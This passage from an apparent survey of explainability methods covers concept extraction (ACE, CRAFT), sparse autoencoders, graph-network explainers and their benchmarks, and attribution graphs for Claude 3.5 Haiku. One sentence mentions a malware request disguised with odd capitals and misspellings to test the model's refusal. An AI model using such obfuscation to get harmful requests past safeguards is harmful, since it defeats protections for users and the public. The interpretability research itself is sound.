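SHAP and ordinary LRP came between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in accuracy. CRP's lead over every other method was statistically significant. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since those who saw Integrated Gradients did worst but were the most confident, at about 77%. Confidence was nearly as high with CRP, at 76%, but participants rated its explanations the least clear, perhaps because they contained more information.

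The participants knew which fault to look for, so the study does not show how well CRP helps people discover an unknown one. The CRP group saw example pictures as well as heat maps, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Letting the network propose the concepts

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which looks for candidate concepts in images of a single class. ACE cuts each image into segments at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes the segments, passes them through the network and groups those with similar activations. It then discards outliers, treats each group as a concept and uses the TCAV score to measure the concept's importance.

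Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, which a user who tested only "ball" would have missed. The researchers inspected 50 basketball images from the training data and found jerseys in 48.

People found the groups coherent. Thirty participants were 99% accurate at picking out the one segment in six that did not belong, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less when describing a concept in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right, which supports their importance as a group.

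ACE puts each segment in only one group, and it surrounds segments with a filler colour that can itself affect the activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid both problems by using rectangular crops and allowing each crop to contain several concepts. They arrange the activations in a matrix A, with one row per crop, and approximate it as

A ≈ UWᵀ,

where no entry of U or W is negative. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U records how much of each concept a crop contains. If two concepts have the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a crop with activations (4, 2, 1) contains 2 units of the first and 1 of the second.

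CRAFT averages a convolutional network's activations over positions before factorising them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) points out that the resulting concepts do not depend on location, so grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom can count as the same concept. If a concept looks unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. Participants asked whether a crop fit better with the original group or the refined one chose the refined group about 75% of the time.

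### Measuring importance with Sobol indices

Fel and colleagues replace the TCAV score with a measure that does not use gradients. They multiply each concept's amount in U by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuild the activations and record the output Y. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all masks except i) ] / Var(Y).

The index is the output variance that remains when every other mask is held fixed, averaged over the settings of those masks and divided by the total variance. It includes the concept's own effect and its interactions with other concepts.

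If each switch in the two-switch model represents a concept and each mask is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 3/16. Changing x1 produces a variance of 1/4 when x2 is on and 0 when x2 is off, for an average of 1/8. Dividing this average by 3/16 gives an index of 2/3 for x1. By symmetry, x2 also has an index of 2/3, while x3 has an index of 0. The indices sum to more than 1 because the interaction between x1 and x2 is counted in both x1's and x2's. The either-switch model has the same indices, so they cannot show whether a network needs both concepts or just one.

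In deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images, removing or adding concepts in order of Sobol index changed the output faster than doing so in order of TCAV score. This is partly expected, since a Sobol index measures the effect of reducing a concept and the deletion test removes it.

CRAFT also explains single predictions, by tracing each concept back to the pixels with a method such as Grad-CAM. In one example, a network labelled an image of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary heat map showed only which parts of the image influenced the label. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants", which people wear to clear snow.

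To test whether such explanations help, Fel and colleagues had people study explanations for some pictures and then predict the network's output on new ones. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
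| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT did much better than the other methods on the first task, where the network had a bias for participants to find. On the leaf task, it barely beat the plain gradient. None of the methods helped on the fox task, which Fel and colleagues included to represent complex failures, and the concept-based explanations did worse there than the plain gradient.

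### Sparse-autoencoder features

For language models, the main source of concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a much longer list of features. Training keeps most features at zero for any given input, and the autoencoder reconstructs the activations by adding up the directions of the active features. Each feature is meant to have one meaning, unlike single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have extracted tens of thousands of interpretable features from large models, and some researchers link these features into graphs of a model's internal steps.

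Like CRAFT, a sparse autoencoder finds concepts without labelled examples. People or other language models then name each feature from the texts that activate it most, so the names have the weakness that Achtibat and colleagues found in image filters. The number of features is also an obstacle, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations became much less useful to people beyond 32 concepts. However, a single prediction involves only a small fraction of an autoencoder's features.

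Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can identify the features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small with an autoencoder that extracts 32,768 features from its seventh layer. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. SHAP then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

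The experiment measured each feature's real effect by increasing the feature inside GPT-2 and recording the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these effects for 116 features. Importance compares only the sizes of the scores and effects, while direction also accounts for whether a feature pushes towards "wonderful" or "awful".

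| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP was moderately faithful about importance but not at all faithful about direction. Its importance correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but Xie and Al-Moubayed did not reproduce them when they repeated the experiment with random samples of 20 features.

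The failure on direction may come more from averaging the scores over 2,000 sentences than from SHAP itself. For the linear probe, a feature's average score equals its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference depends largely on chance. A feature with a weight of 0.5 and means of 0.20 and 0.22 gets a score of −0.01, although it counts as evidence for a positive review. The probe weights do not depend on this difference, which would explain why they did much better on direction.

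The scores for individual sentences support this explanation. Among the active features, these local scores had a correlation with the direction of the effect of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. The local scores therefore retain a little information about direction.

The experiment also combines two questions, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions changed GPT-2. SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so errors in them cannot explain the low correlations. The probe and GPT-2 may instead use the features differently. A user who reads the scores as an explanation of GPT-2 would still be misled.

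For the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, far higher than their correlations with the measured effects, so comparing the methods with one another did not reveal the problem.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew the source of the change. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only opinionated word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so no single one stands out. All these results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

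## GNNExplainer and other subgraph explanations

A graph neural network can take a molecule as input, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and predict whether the molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it causes genetic mutations. A common test case is MUTAG, a collection of 4,337 molecules labelled by their mutagenic effect on a species of bacteria. Chemists associate mutagenicity with certain groups of atoms, such as the nitro group (NO2), and a useful explanation should identify such a group as a whole. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first general method for doing this, which returns a small part of the input graph, called a subgraph.

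### Message passing, and what atom scores leave out

A graph neural network represents each atom in a molecule as a list of numbers, which at first may record only the element. In each layer, every atom receives a message from each atom bonded to it. The network combines these messages, often by adding or averaging them, and uses the result to update the atom's numbers. After three layers, an atom's numbers can reflect atoms up to three bonds away. To classify the molecule, the network pools the numbers of all the atoms.

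Scores for single atoms can leave out the effect of the bonds between them. For example, suppose a nitrogen atom and an oxygen atom are bonded and each starts with the value 1. In each of two layers, an atom's new value is its own value plus its neighbour's, and the output is the sum of the final values. Both atoms go from 1 to 2 to 4, so the output is 8, and an attribution method that treats them alike gives each a score of 4. Without the bond, both atoms would stay at 1 and the output would be 2, so three quarters of the output depends on the bond. The scores do not show this, because two unconnected atoms that each started at 4 would get the same scores.

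In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection, that a node's score does not show whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections. Scoring edges separately has a similar weakness. Ying and colleagues point out that an edge may matter only when another path joins its two ends to form a ring.

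### GNNExplainer's objective

GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph that has the most mutual information with the prediction:

MI(Y, (S, X)) = H(Y) − H(Y | S, X).

Here Y is the predicted class, S is the subgraph, X holds the features of its nodes, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the network is already trained. The best subgraph is therefore the one that gives the least uncertain prediction when it is the network's only input. A limit on the subgraph's size keeps the explanation short.

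Minimising uncertainty can select a subgraph for which the network is certain of the wrong class. If the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 for one subgraph and 0.01 for another, the entropies are 0.47 and 0.08 bits, so minimising entropy selects the second. To explain a particular class, Ying and colleagues instead minimise −log p, where p is the probability of that class. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.11 for the first subgraph and 4.61 for the second.

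### From a soft mask to a subgraph

Testing every subgraph is impractical. The molecules in MUTAG have about 31 bonds on average, which allows around two billion subsets of bonds. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, called a soft mask, and adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent:

minimise over M: −log P(Y = y | A ⊙ σ(M), X).

A is a table with a 1 for every pair of connected nodes, and M is a table of the numbers being adjusted. The function σ maps each number in M to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies A and σ(M) entry by entry.

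In theory, each weight is the probability that a random subgraph contains the edge, and the method should minimise the average uncertainty over these subgraphs. In practice, it minimises the uncertainty for a single averaged graph, which would bound the intended quantity if the network were convex. Ying and colleagues concede that neural networks are not convex, but rely on their finding that the procedure often gives good explanations anyway. They call the method model-agnostic because it works on any graph architecture that passes messages, but it needs gradients.

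A second mask, F, selects features. Multiplying a feature by zero would make it look unimportant whenever its value was already close to zero, which is the blind spot that Integrated Gradients has with a black baseline. GNNExplainer avoids this by replacing masked features with values Z drawn from the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F,

where X_S holds the original features.

Two penalties shape the masks. The size penalty adds up the mask's values, which discourages large explanations. The entropy penalty is highest for values near 0.5, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. To see what they do, let three bonds be the switches of the two-switch model, with weights m1, m2 and m3, and treat the model's output as the probability of "mutagenic". The loss with a size penalty is

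−log(m1 + m2 − 1) + λ(m1 + m2 + m3).

For any λ between 0 and 1, the best mask is 1, 1, 0, which is the correct explanation. In the either-switch model, every mask with m1 + m2 = 1 and m3 = 0 is equally good, including 0.5, 0.5, 0. The entropy penalty breaks the tie in favour of 1, 0, 0 or 0, 1, 0. GNNExplainer therefore distinguishes the two models, unlike SHAP, but for the either-switch model it reports only one of the two sufficient bonds.

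The last step discards edges with low weights. In their experiments, Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to that of the correct answer when they knew it, and to 10 for real data. A nitro group has only two bonds between its own atoms, so an explanation of size 10 will usually include other parts of the molecule. When the network classifies whole graphs, the remaining edges may form separate pieces. For chemistry, Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece.

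### Tests on planted motifs and molecules

Ying and colleagues built artificial graphs in which they knew what determined each label. To make one of them, BA-Shapes, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random network of 300 nodes and then added random edges. The graph neural network has to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside all of them. The edges of the house, called the planted motif, serve as the correct explanation. Other datasets have six-node rings or three-by-three grids attached to a tree.

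GNNExplainer's edge scores matched the motifs 17.1% better on average than those of the alternatives, and 43.0% better on the grids. It was compared with only two alternatives, a plain gradient method and the attention weights of a separately trained network.

The evidence on real molecules consists of example pictures in which GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring and the NH2 and NO2 groups. Ying and colleagues count these as correct because chemists know they are mutagenic.

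### PGExplainer: one network for many explanations

GNNExplainer starts a new optimisation for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a second network, PGExplainer, to produce the masks. PGExplainer takes the numbers that the original network computed for a bond's two atoms and returns the probability that the bond belongs in the explanation. During training, it samples soft masks from these probabilities and learns to preserve the original network's predictions across many molecules. It can then explain a new molecule without further training, up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer.

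Luo and colleagues also report better agreement with planted motifs, but later tests have been less favourable. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The first two columns of results come from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), and the last from *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022).

| Dataset | Motif | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PGExplainer, 2022 |
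|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | house | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.952 |
| Tree-Cycles | ring | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.820 |
| Tree-Grid | grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.539 |

PGExplainer's score on the grids fell from good to nearly chance. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also found that PGExplainer performed worse than first reported, and cites a reproduction study with a similar conclusion.

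### SubgraphX: searching for a connected piece

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches subgraphs directly. It starts with the whole molecule and removes one atom at a time. If the molecule falls apart, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so the explanation is always connected. A Monte Carlo tree search chooses which removals to try next, balancing those that have led to good subgraphs against those it has rarely tried.

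SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, treating the subgraph as one player and each nearby atom as another. It estimates this value from T random sets of the other players:

score = (1/T) Σₜ [f(Sₜ with the subgraph) − f(Sₜ)].

It leaves atoms out by setting their features to zero, but keeps their bonds because graph networks are very sensitive to changes in structure. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

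Scoring a group as a whole counts the interactions among its members. In the two-switch model, x1 and x2 each have a Shapley value of 1/2, but treated as a single player they have a value of 1. The values are the same in the either-switch model, so SubgraphX, unlike GNNExplainer, cannot distinguish two inputs that are both necessary from two that can substitute for each other.

SubgraphX's search is slow. On molecules with about 25 atoms, it took 78 seconds per explanation, compared with 16 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.02 seconds for PGExplainer, which first needed 362 seconds of training. SubgraphX restricts the other players to atoms within reach of the network's layers. Without that restriction, it took 865 seconds and the explanations were no better.

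### GNN-LRP: relevance for walks

Schnake and colleagues' method, GNN-LRP, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to assign relevance to walks. A walk is a route that information can take through the network, with one step per layer, and a step may stay at the same atom. At each layer, GNN-LRP applies an ordinary propagation rule but follows only the relevance that passes through the next atom on the walk.

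The earlier two-atom network has eight walks. The output of 8 divides equally between the two atoms, and each share divides equally again at both layers, so every walk receives 1. Two walks each stay at a single atom, and the other six cross the bond. The walk scores therefore show the bond's contribution of 6, which the atom scores did not.

In one test, Schnake and colleagues added nodes in the order given by each explanation and averaged the network's output along the way. For a network trained on artificial graphs, GNN-LRP scored 3.92 and GNNExplainer 3.81, where higher is better. For a network that classified the sentiment of sentences from their grammatical structure, GNNExplainer was slightly ahead, at 20.23 to 20.05. Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP systematically the best method, but its lead over GNNExplainer was often small.

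The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. A molecule with 30 atoms and about two bonds per atom has around 800 walks in a three-layer network, and each further layer roughly triples that number. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds the most relevant walks without listing them all, in time that grows polynomially with depth. The search is exact for walks through individual neurons and approximate for walks through nodes.

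### Counterfactuals that delete edges

CF-GNNExplainer, one of the first counterfactual methods for graphs, looks for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes the predicted class. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* lists CF-GNNExplainer's accuracy against planted motifs as 0.96 for both houses and grids, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for GNNExplainer. Part of this difference may come from CF-GNNExplainer's shorter explanations, since a method that selects only a few edges does not have to recover the whole motif.

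In chemistry, deleting a bond can leave a structure that is not a possible molecule. Deletions also explain a "non-mutagenic" prediction poorly, because the reason may be that the molecule lacks a nitro group, and no deletion can add one.

### Concepts shared by many graphs

The explanations so far describe one graph at a time, so users have to spot recurring patterns themselves. GCExplainer (2021) searches for these patterns in the network's activations. As described in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), it clusters nodes with similar final activations and treats each cluster as a concept. It illustrates each concept with the five nodes closest to the cluster's centre and their surroundings. The explanation of a single prediction can then refer to the concept its node belongs to, such as "part of a house".

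Magister and colleagues found that their version, which is not post-hoc because it builds the concepts into the network during training, often predicted the labels better from the concepts alone.

Concepts based on exact patterns work less well in large, irregular graphs. *GnnXemplar* (2025) found that methods that describe classes of graphs by their motifs did badly when adapted to classify nodes, because exact copies of a subgraph are rare in real data.

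### Two fidelity measures

For real molecules, researchers usually judge a subgraph by its effect on the prediction. Suppose the network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. This falls to 0.30 without the subgraph, and is 0.85 with only the subgraph. The two fidelity measures are

Fidelity+ = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

Fidelity− = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

A high Fidelity+ means the subgraph is necessary for the prediction, and a Fidelity− near zero means it is sufficient. Redundancy can give a good explanation a low Fidelity+, just as it can lower leave-one-out scores. If either of two nitro groups is sufficient for the prediction, removing one barely changes the probability. The whole molecule always has a perfect Fidelity− of 0, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size.

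Yuan and colleagues reported a Fidelity+ of 0.55 for SubgraphX, 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. This measure suits SubgraphX, whose Shapley score already averages the effect of removing the subgraph, while the other two methods look for subgraphs that preserve the prediction. But SubgraphX has also done well on Fidelity−, which measures how well the subgraph preserves the prediction. *SliceGX* (2025) reports results for SubgraphX and GNNExplainer on four datasets, and SubgraphX had the better Fidelity− on all four and the better Fidelity+ on three.

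### What happens when part of a graph is missing

Like LIME and SHAP, both measures depend on the network's output for unrealistic inputs, such as a nitro group with no molecule around it. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) therefore uses fidelity only to compare methods under the same procedure. It leaves the bonds in place, swaps the features of the masked nodes at random within the graph, and averages over ten swaps.

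Other researchers retrain or fine-tune the network on cut graphs before measuring fidelity. The network has then been trained on such graphs, but the score applies to the changed network rather than the one that made the prediction.

Even removing a single edge is ambiguous. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting the edge from silencing its message, which means setting the message to zero. If a node averages messages from three neighbours and one of them sends the value 6, deleting the other two edges leaves an average of 6. Silencing their messages instead gives (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, because the node still counts three neighbours.

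Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges with two versions of Integrated Gradients, one for each kind of removal, and scored both rankings under both kinds. The two kinds gave the same results for networks that simply add up messages, as the theory predicts. For the other networks, how the two rankings compared depended on the kind of removal in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture. In nine of these, each ranking scored better under the kind used to build it. GNNExplainer's score also changed with the kind of removal in seven of the 11, even though its ranking was held fixed. A difference in fidelity between two methods may therefore come from how the software removes edges.

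### A planted motif may not be what the network uses

Planted motifs avoid some of these problems, but Faber and colleagues objected in 2021 that the network may not rely on the motif, since it can use anything that predicts the label.

On the BA-2Motifs dataset, an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the network and still score poorly against the ground truth. Half of the graphs contain a five-node ring, and half contain a house, which is the same ring with one extra edge. A network could tell the classes apart by that edge alone, in which case an explanation that highlighted only that edge would be perfectly faithful. But the ground truth includes all six edges of the house, so if the explanation scored every other edge equally, its AUC would be 0.58, barely better than chance.

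Researchers disagree about which explanation is correct for MUTAG. Ying and colleagues count identifying the carbon ring as a success for GNNExplainer, and Yuan and colleagues do the same for SubgraphX. Luo and colleagues count it as a mistake because carbon rings are common in both classes, and they accept only NH2 and NO2. All three judgments are based on chemistry or the dataset, and none establishes what the trained network uses.

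Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, add that laboratory labels like MUTAG's may depend on subtler factors than the known groups. Their benchmark avoids this by labelling 50,000 real molecules with explicit rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron. To check that their networks relied on the relevant atoms, they replaced those atoms with carbon. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole, a structure of two joined rings. It fell only from 94.0 to 39.6 for a task with hundreds of possible patterns, so it is less certain that the network relied only on the relevant atoms there.

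### Recent benchmarks

Proszewska and colleagues tested each explainer on molecules with and without the pattern. For molecules with the pattern, they measured how well the atom scores distinguished its atoms from the others, where 0.5 is chance. For molecules without it, they counted how often no atom stood out, which they treated as the correct result.

| Method | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
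|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The gradient methods were better at finding a pattern, but they often highlighted atoms in molecules that had none. SubgraphX rarely made that mistake. GNNExplainer did worse than SubgraphX whether or not the pattern was present. When the researchers scored bonds instead of atoms, PGExplainer scored highest at finding patterns, with 0.72, but only 0.02 when the pattern was absent. A user who did not already know whether a molecule contained the pattern would have little reason to trust PGExplainer's highlights.

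Other benchmarks do not need a known answer. GNNX-Bench examines how stable mask-based explanations are and how much they depend on the network's architecture. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight explainers on ten node or edge prediction tasks. They deleted edges in order of importance and counted how often the output was lower than after the same number of random deletions. For node classification, this happened at 86% of steps with gradient times input but only 54% with GNNExplainer. For node features, the rates were closer, at 94% and 90%. Gradient times input took about 0.01 seconds per explanation, and GNNExplainer took 0.87.

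Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input for most graph tasks. They did not compare it with PGExplainer, SubgraphX or GNN-LRP, which did not meet their requirements for software licences and types of output. The study also did not cover classifying whole graphs, such as molecules.

A theoretical result suggests why a method that needs so little compute can perform about as well as GNNExplainer. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) analyses a simple case in which a node's score is the sum of contributions from its neighbours. In this case, the subgraph that best satisfies GNNExplainer's original objective contains exactly the edges with a positive gradient times input, so the optimisation can only recover what one backward pass provides. The proof does not cover edges that matter only in combination, which are the reason for looking for subgraphs.

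## Attribution graphs of a language model's internal steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. A heat map of each word's importance would probably look similar in both cases, because the answer depends on "Dallas" and "capital" either way.

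An attribution graph shows the steps between a model's input and its output. Its nodes are the input tokens, internal features and candidate next tokens, and its edges give the effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Haiku. Its graph for the Dallas prompt contains both a path through "Texas" and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

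### Replacing neurons with readable features

Each transformer layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using sparse features, which are easier to name than neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP in the computation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders this way on the small model GPT-2.

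Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ), ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ.

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the feature activations, and ŷₗ is the estimated MLP output. The sum runs over layers k up to l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and training adjusts the matrices E and D to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on a typical token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

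Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so this rate does not apply to ordinary text.

The method explains a particular answer by building a local replacement model for that prompt. This model adds an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values in the original run. The error terms guarantee that the model reproduces the original output exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the features capture the right mechanism.

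### Edges, and their relation to gradients

With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier features' activations. The edge from a source s to a target t is

e(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the gradient of the target's input with respect to it, counting only routes that do not pass through other features. The edges into a feature add up to its input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital", 1 from "Dallas" and −0.5 from an error term. Its input is then 5.5.

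Each edge is therefore an instance of gradient times input, and CP-LRP holds the same attention weights and normalization denominators constant. A heat-map method carries the calculation back to the input tokens and sums the contributions from all paths, whereas an attribution graph stops at every feature and keeps the contributions separate. GNN-LRP similarly keeps separate scores for walks through a molecule.

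Standard attribution graphs show only active features, so they can miss inputs that matter because they keep a feature off. If the ReLU in the two-switch toy model is a feature, it receives edges of 1, 1 and 0 from the switches and −1 from the constant. But the either-switch model can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and this ReLU is off at (1, 1, 1), so the graph would have no path from the switches to the output.

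Haiku has a similar mechanism. Its "can't answer" features tend to be on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed "can't answer" features are missing from the graph unless a researcher adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing such prompts with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

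### Pruning and grouping by hand

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output along every path. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

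where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths with one more step. For example, if "say Austin" supplies 0.6 of the input to the output node, and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", that path contributes 0.3. A direct edge of 0.2 from "Texas" to the output would raise its influence to 0.5. Because of the absolute values, a node that opposes the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

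The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers name the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, one feature in the "Texas" group responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

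The finished diagram has one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital". Both lead to "say Austin" and then to the answer. The diagram is much simpler than the graph it comes from, and it depends on the researchers' judgment about which features belong together.

### Changing "Texas" to "California"

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features inside the original Haiku. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects. When they set the "Dallas" features to negative values, the "Texas" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals.

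The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a version of the prompt about Oakland, then activated them in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". Amplifying features strongly enough can make a model mention almost anything related to them, but the model named California's capital rather than California itself, which suggests that a later step looked up the capital of whichever state the features represented. Some swaps to places that are not US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention.

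The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" also supports the answer, so these tests do not show that the model relied only on the two-step route. Some of the changes inside the network are also weak evidence, because the procedure holds activations in place up to a chosen layer, which makes direct effects on features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

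In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the method is less reliable for long chains of steps than for short ones.

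### How often it works, and what it leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing.

One reason the graphs fail is that they take attention patterns as given. In one example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended and answered "(B)", which was 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks tokens following "(B)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to the graph. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead identifies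 the signals that cause attention between two tokens, which needs only one forward pass and no replacement model.

Error terms are another obstacle because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. When a request for malware was disguised with odd capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

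Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from tokens and features. A newer design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which lets the number of active features vary from layer to layer, scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness over 100 prompts. A version with the same overall budget that selected features separately in each layer scored 0.577 and 0.894. Even with the better design, error terms account for more than a third of the influence on the output.

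The transcoder can also simplify the mechanism too much. For a prompt that pairs Copenhagen with its country, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it hides how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other over several layers. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

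### Relevance patching

Component attribution measures how much an existing part of the model, such as a neuron or an attention head, contributed to the output. It does not require a transcoder. The standard test, activation patching, copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and records the change in the output. This measures each effect directly but requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

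Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation:

score = (activation in the second run − activation in the original run) · ρ.

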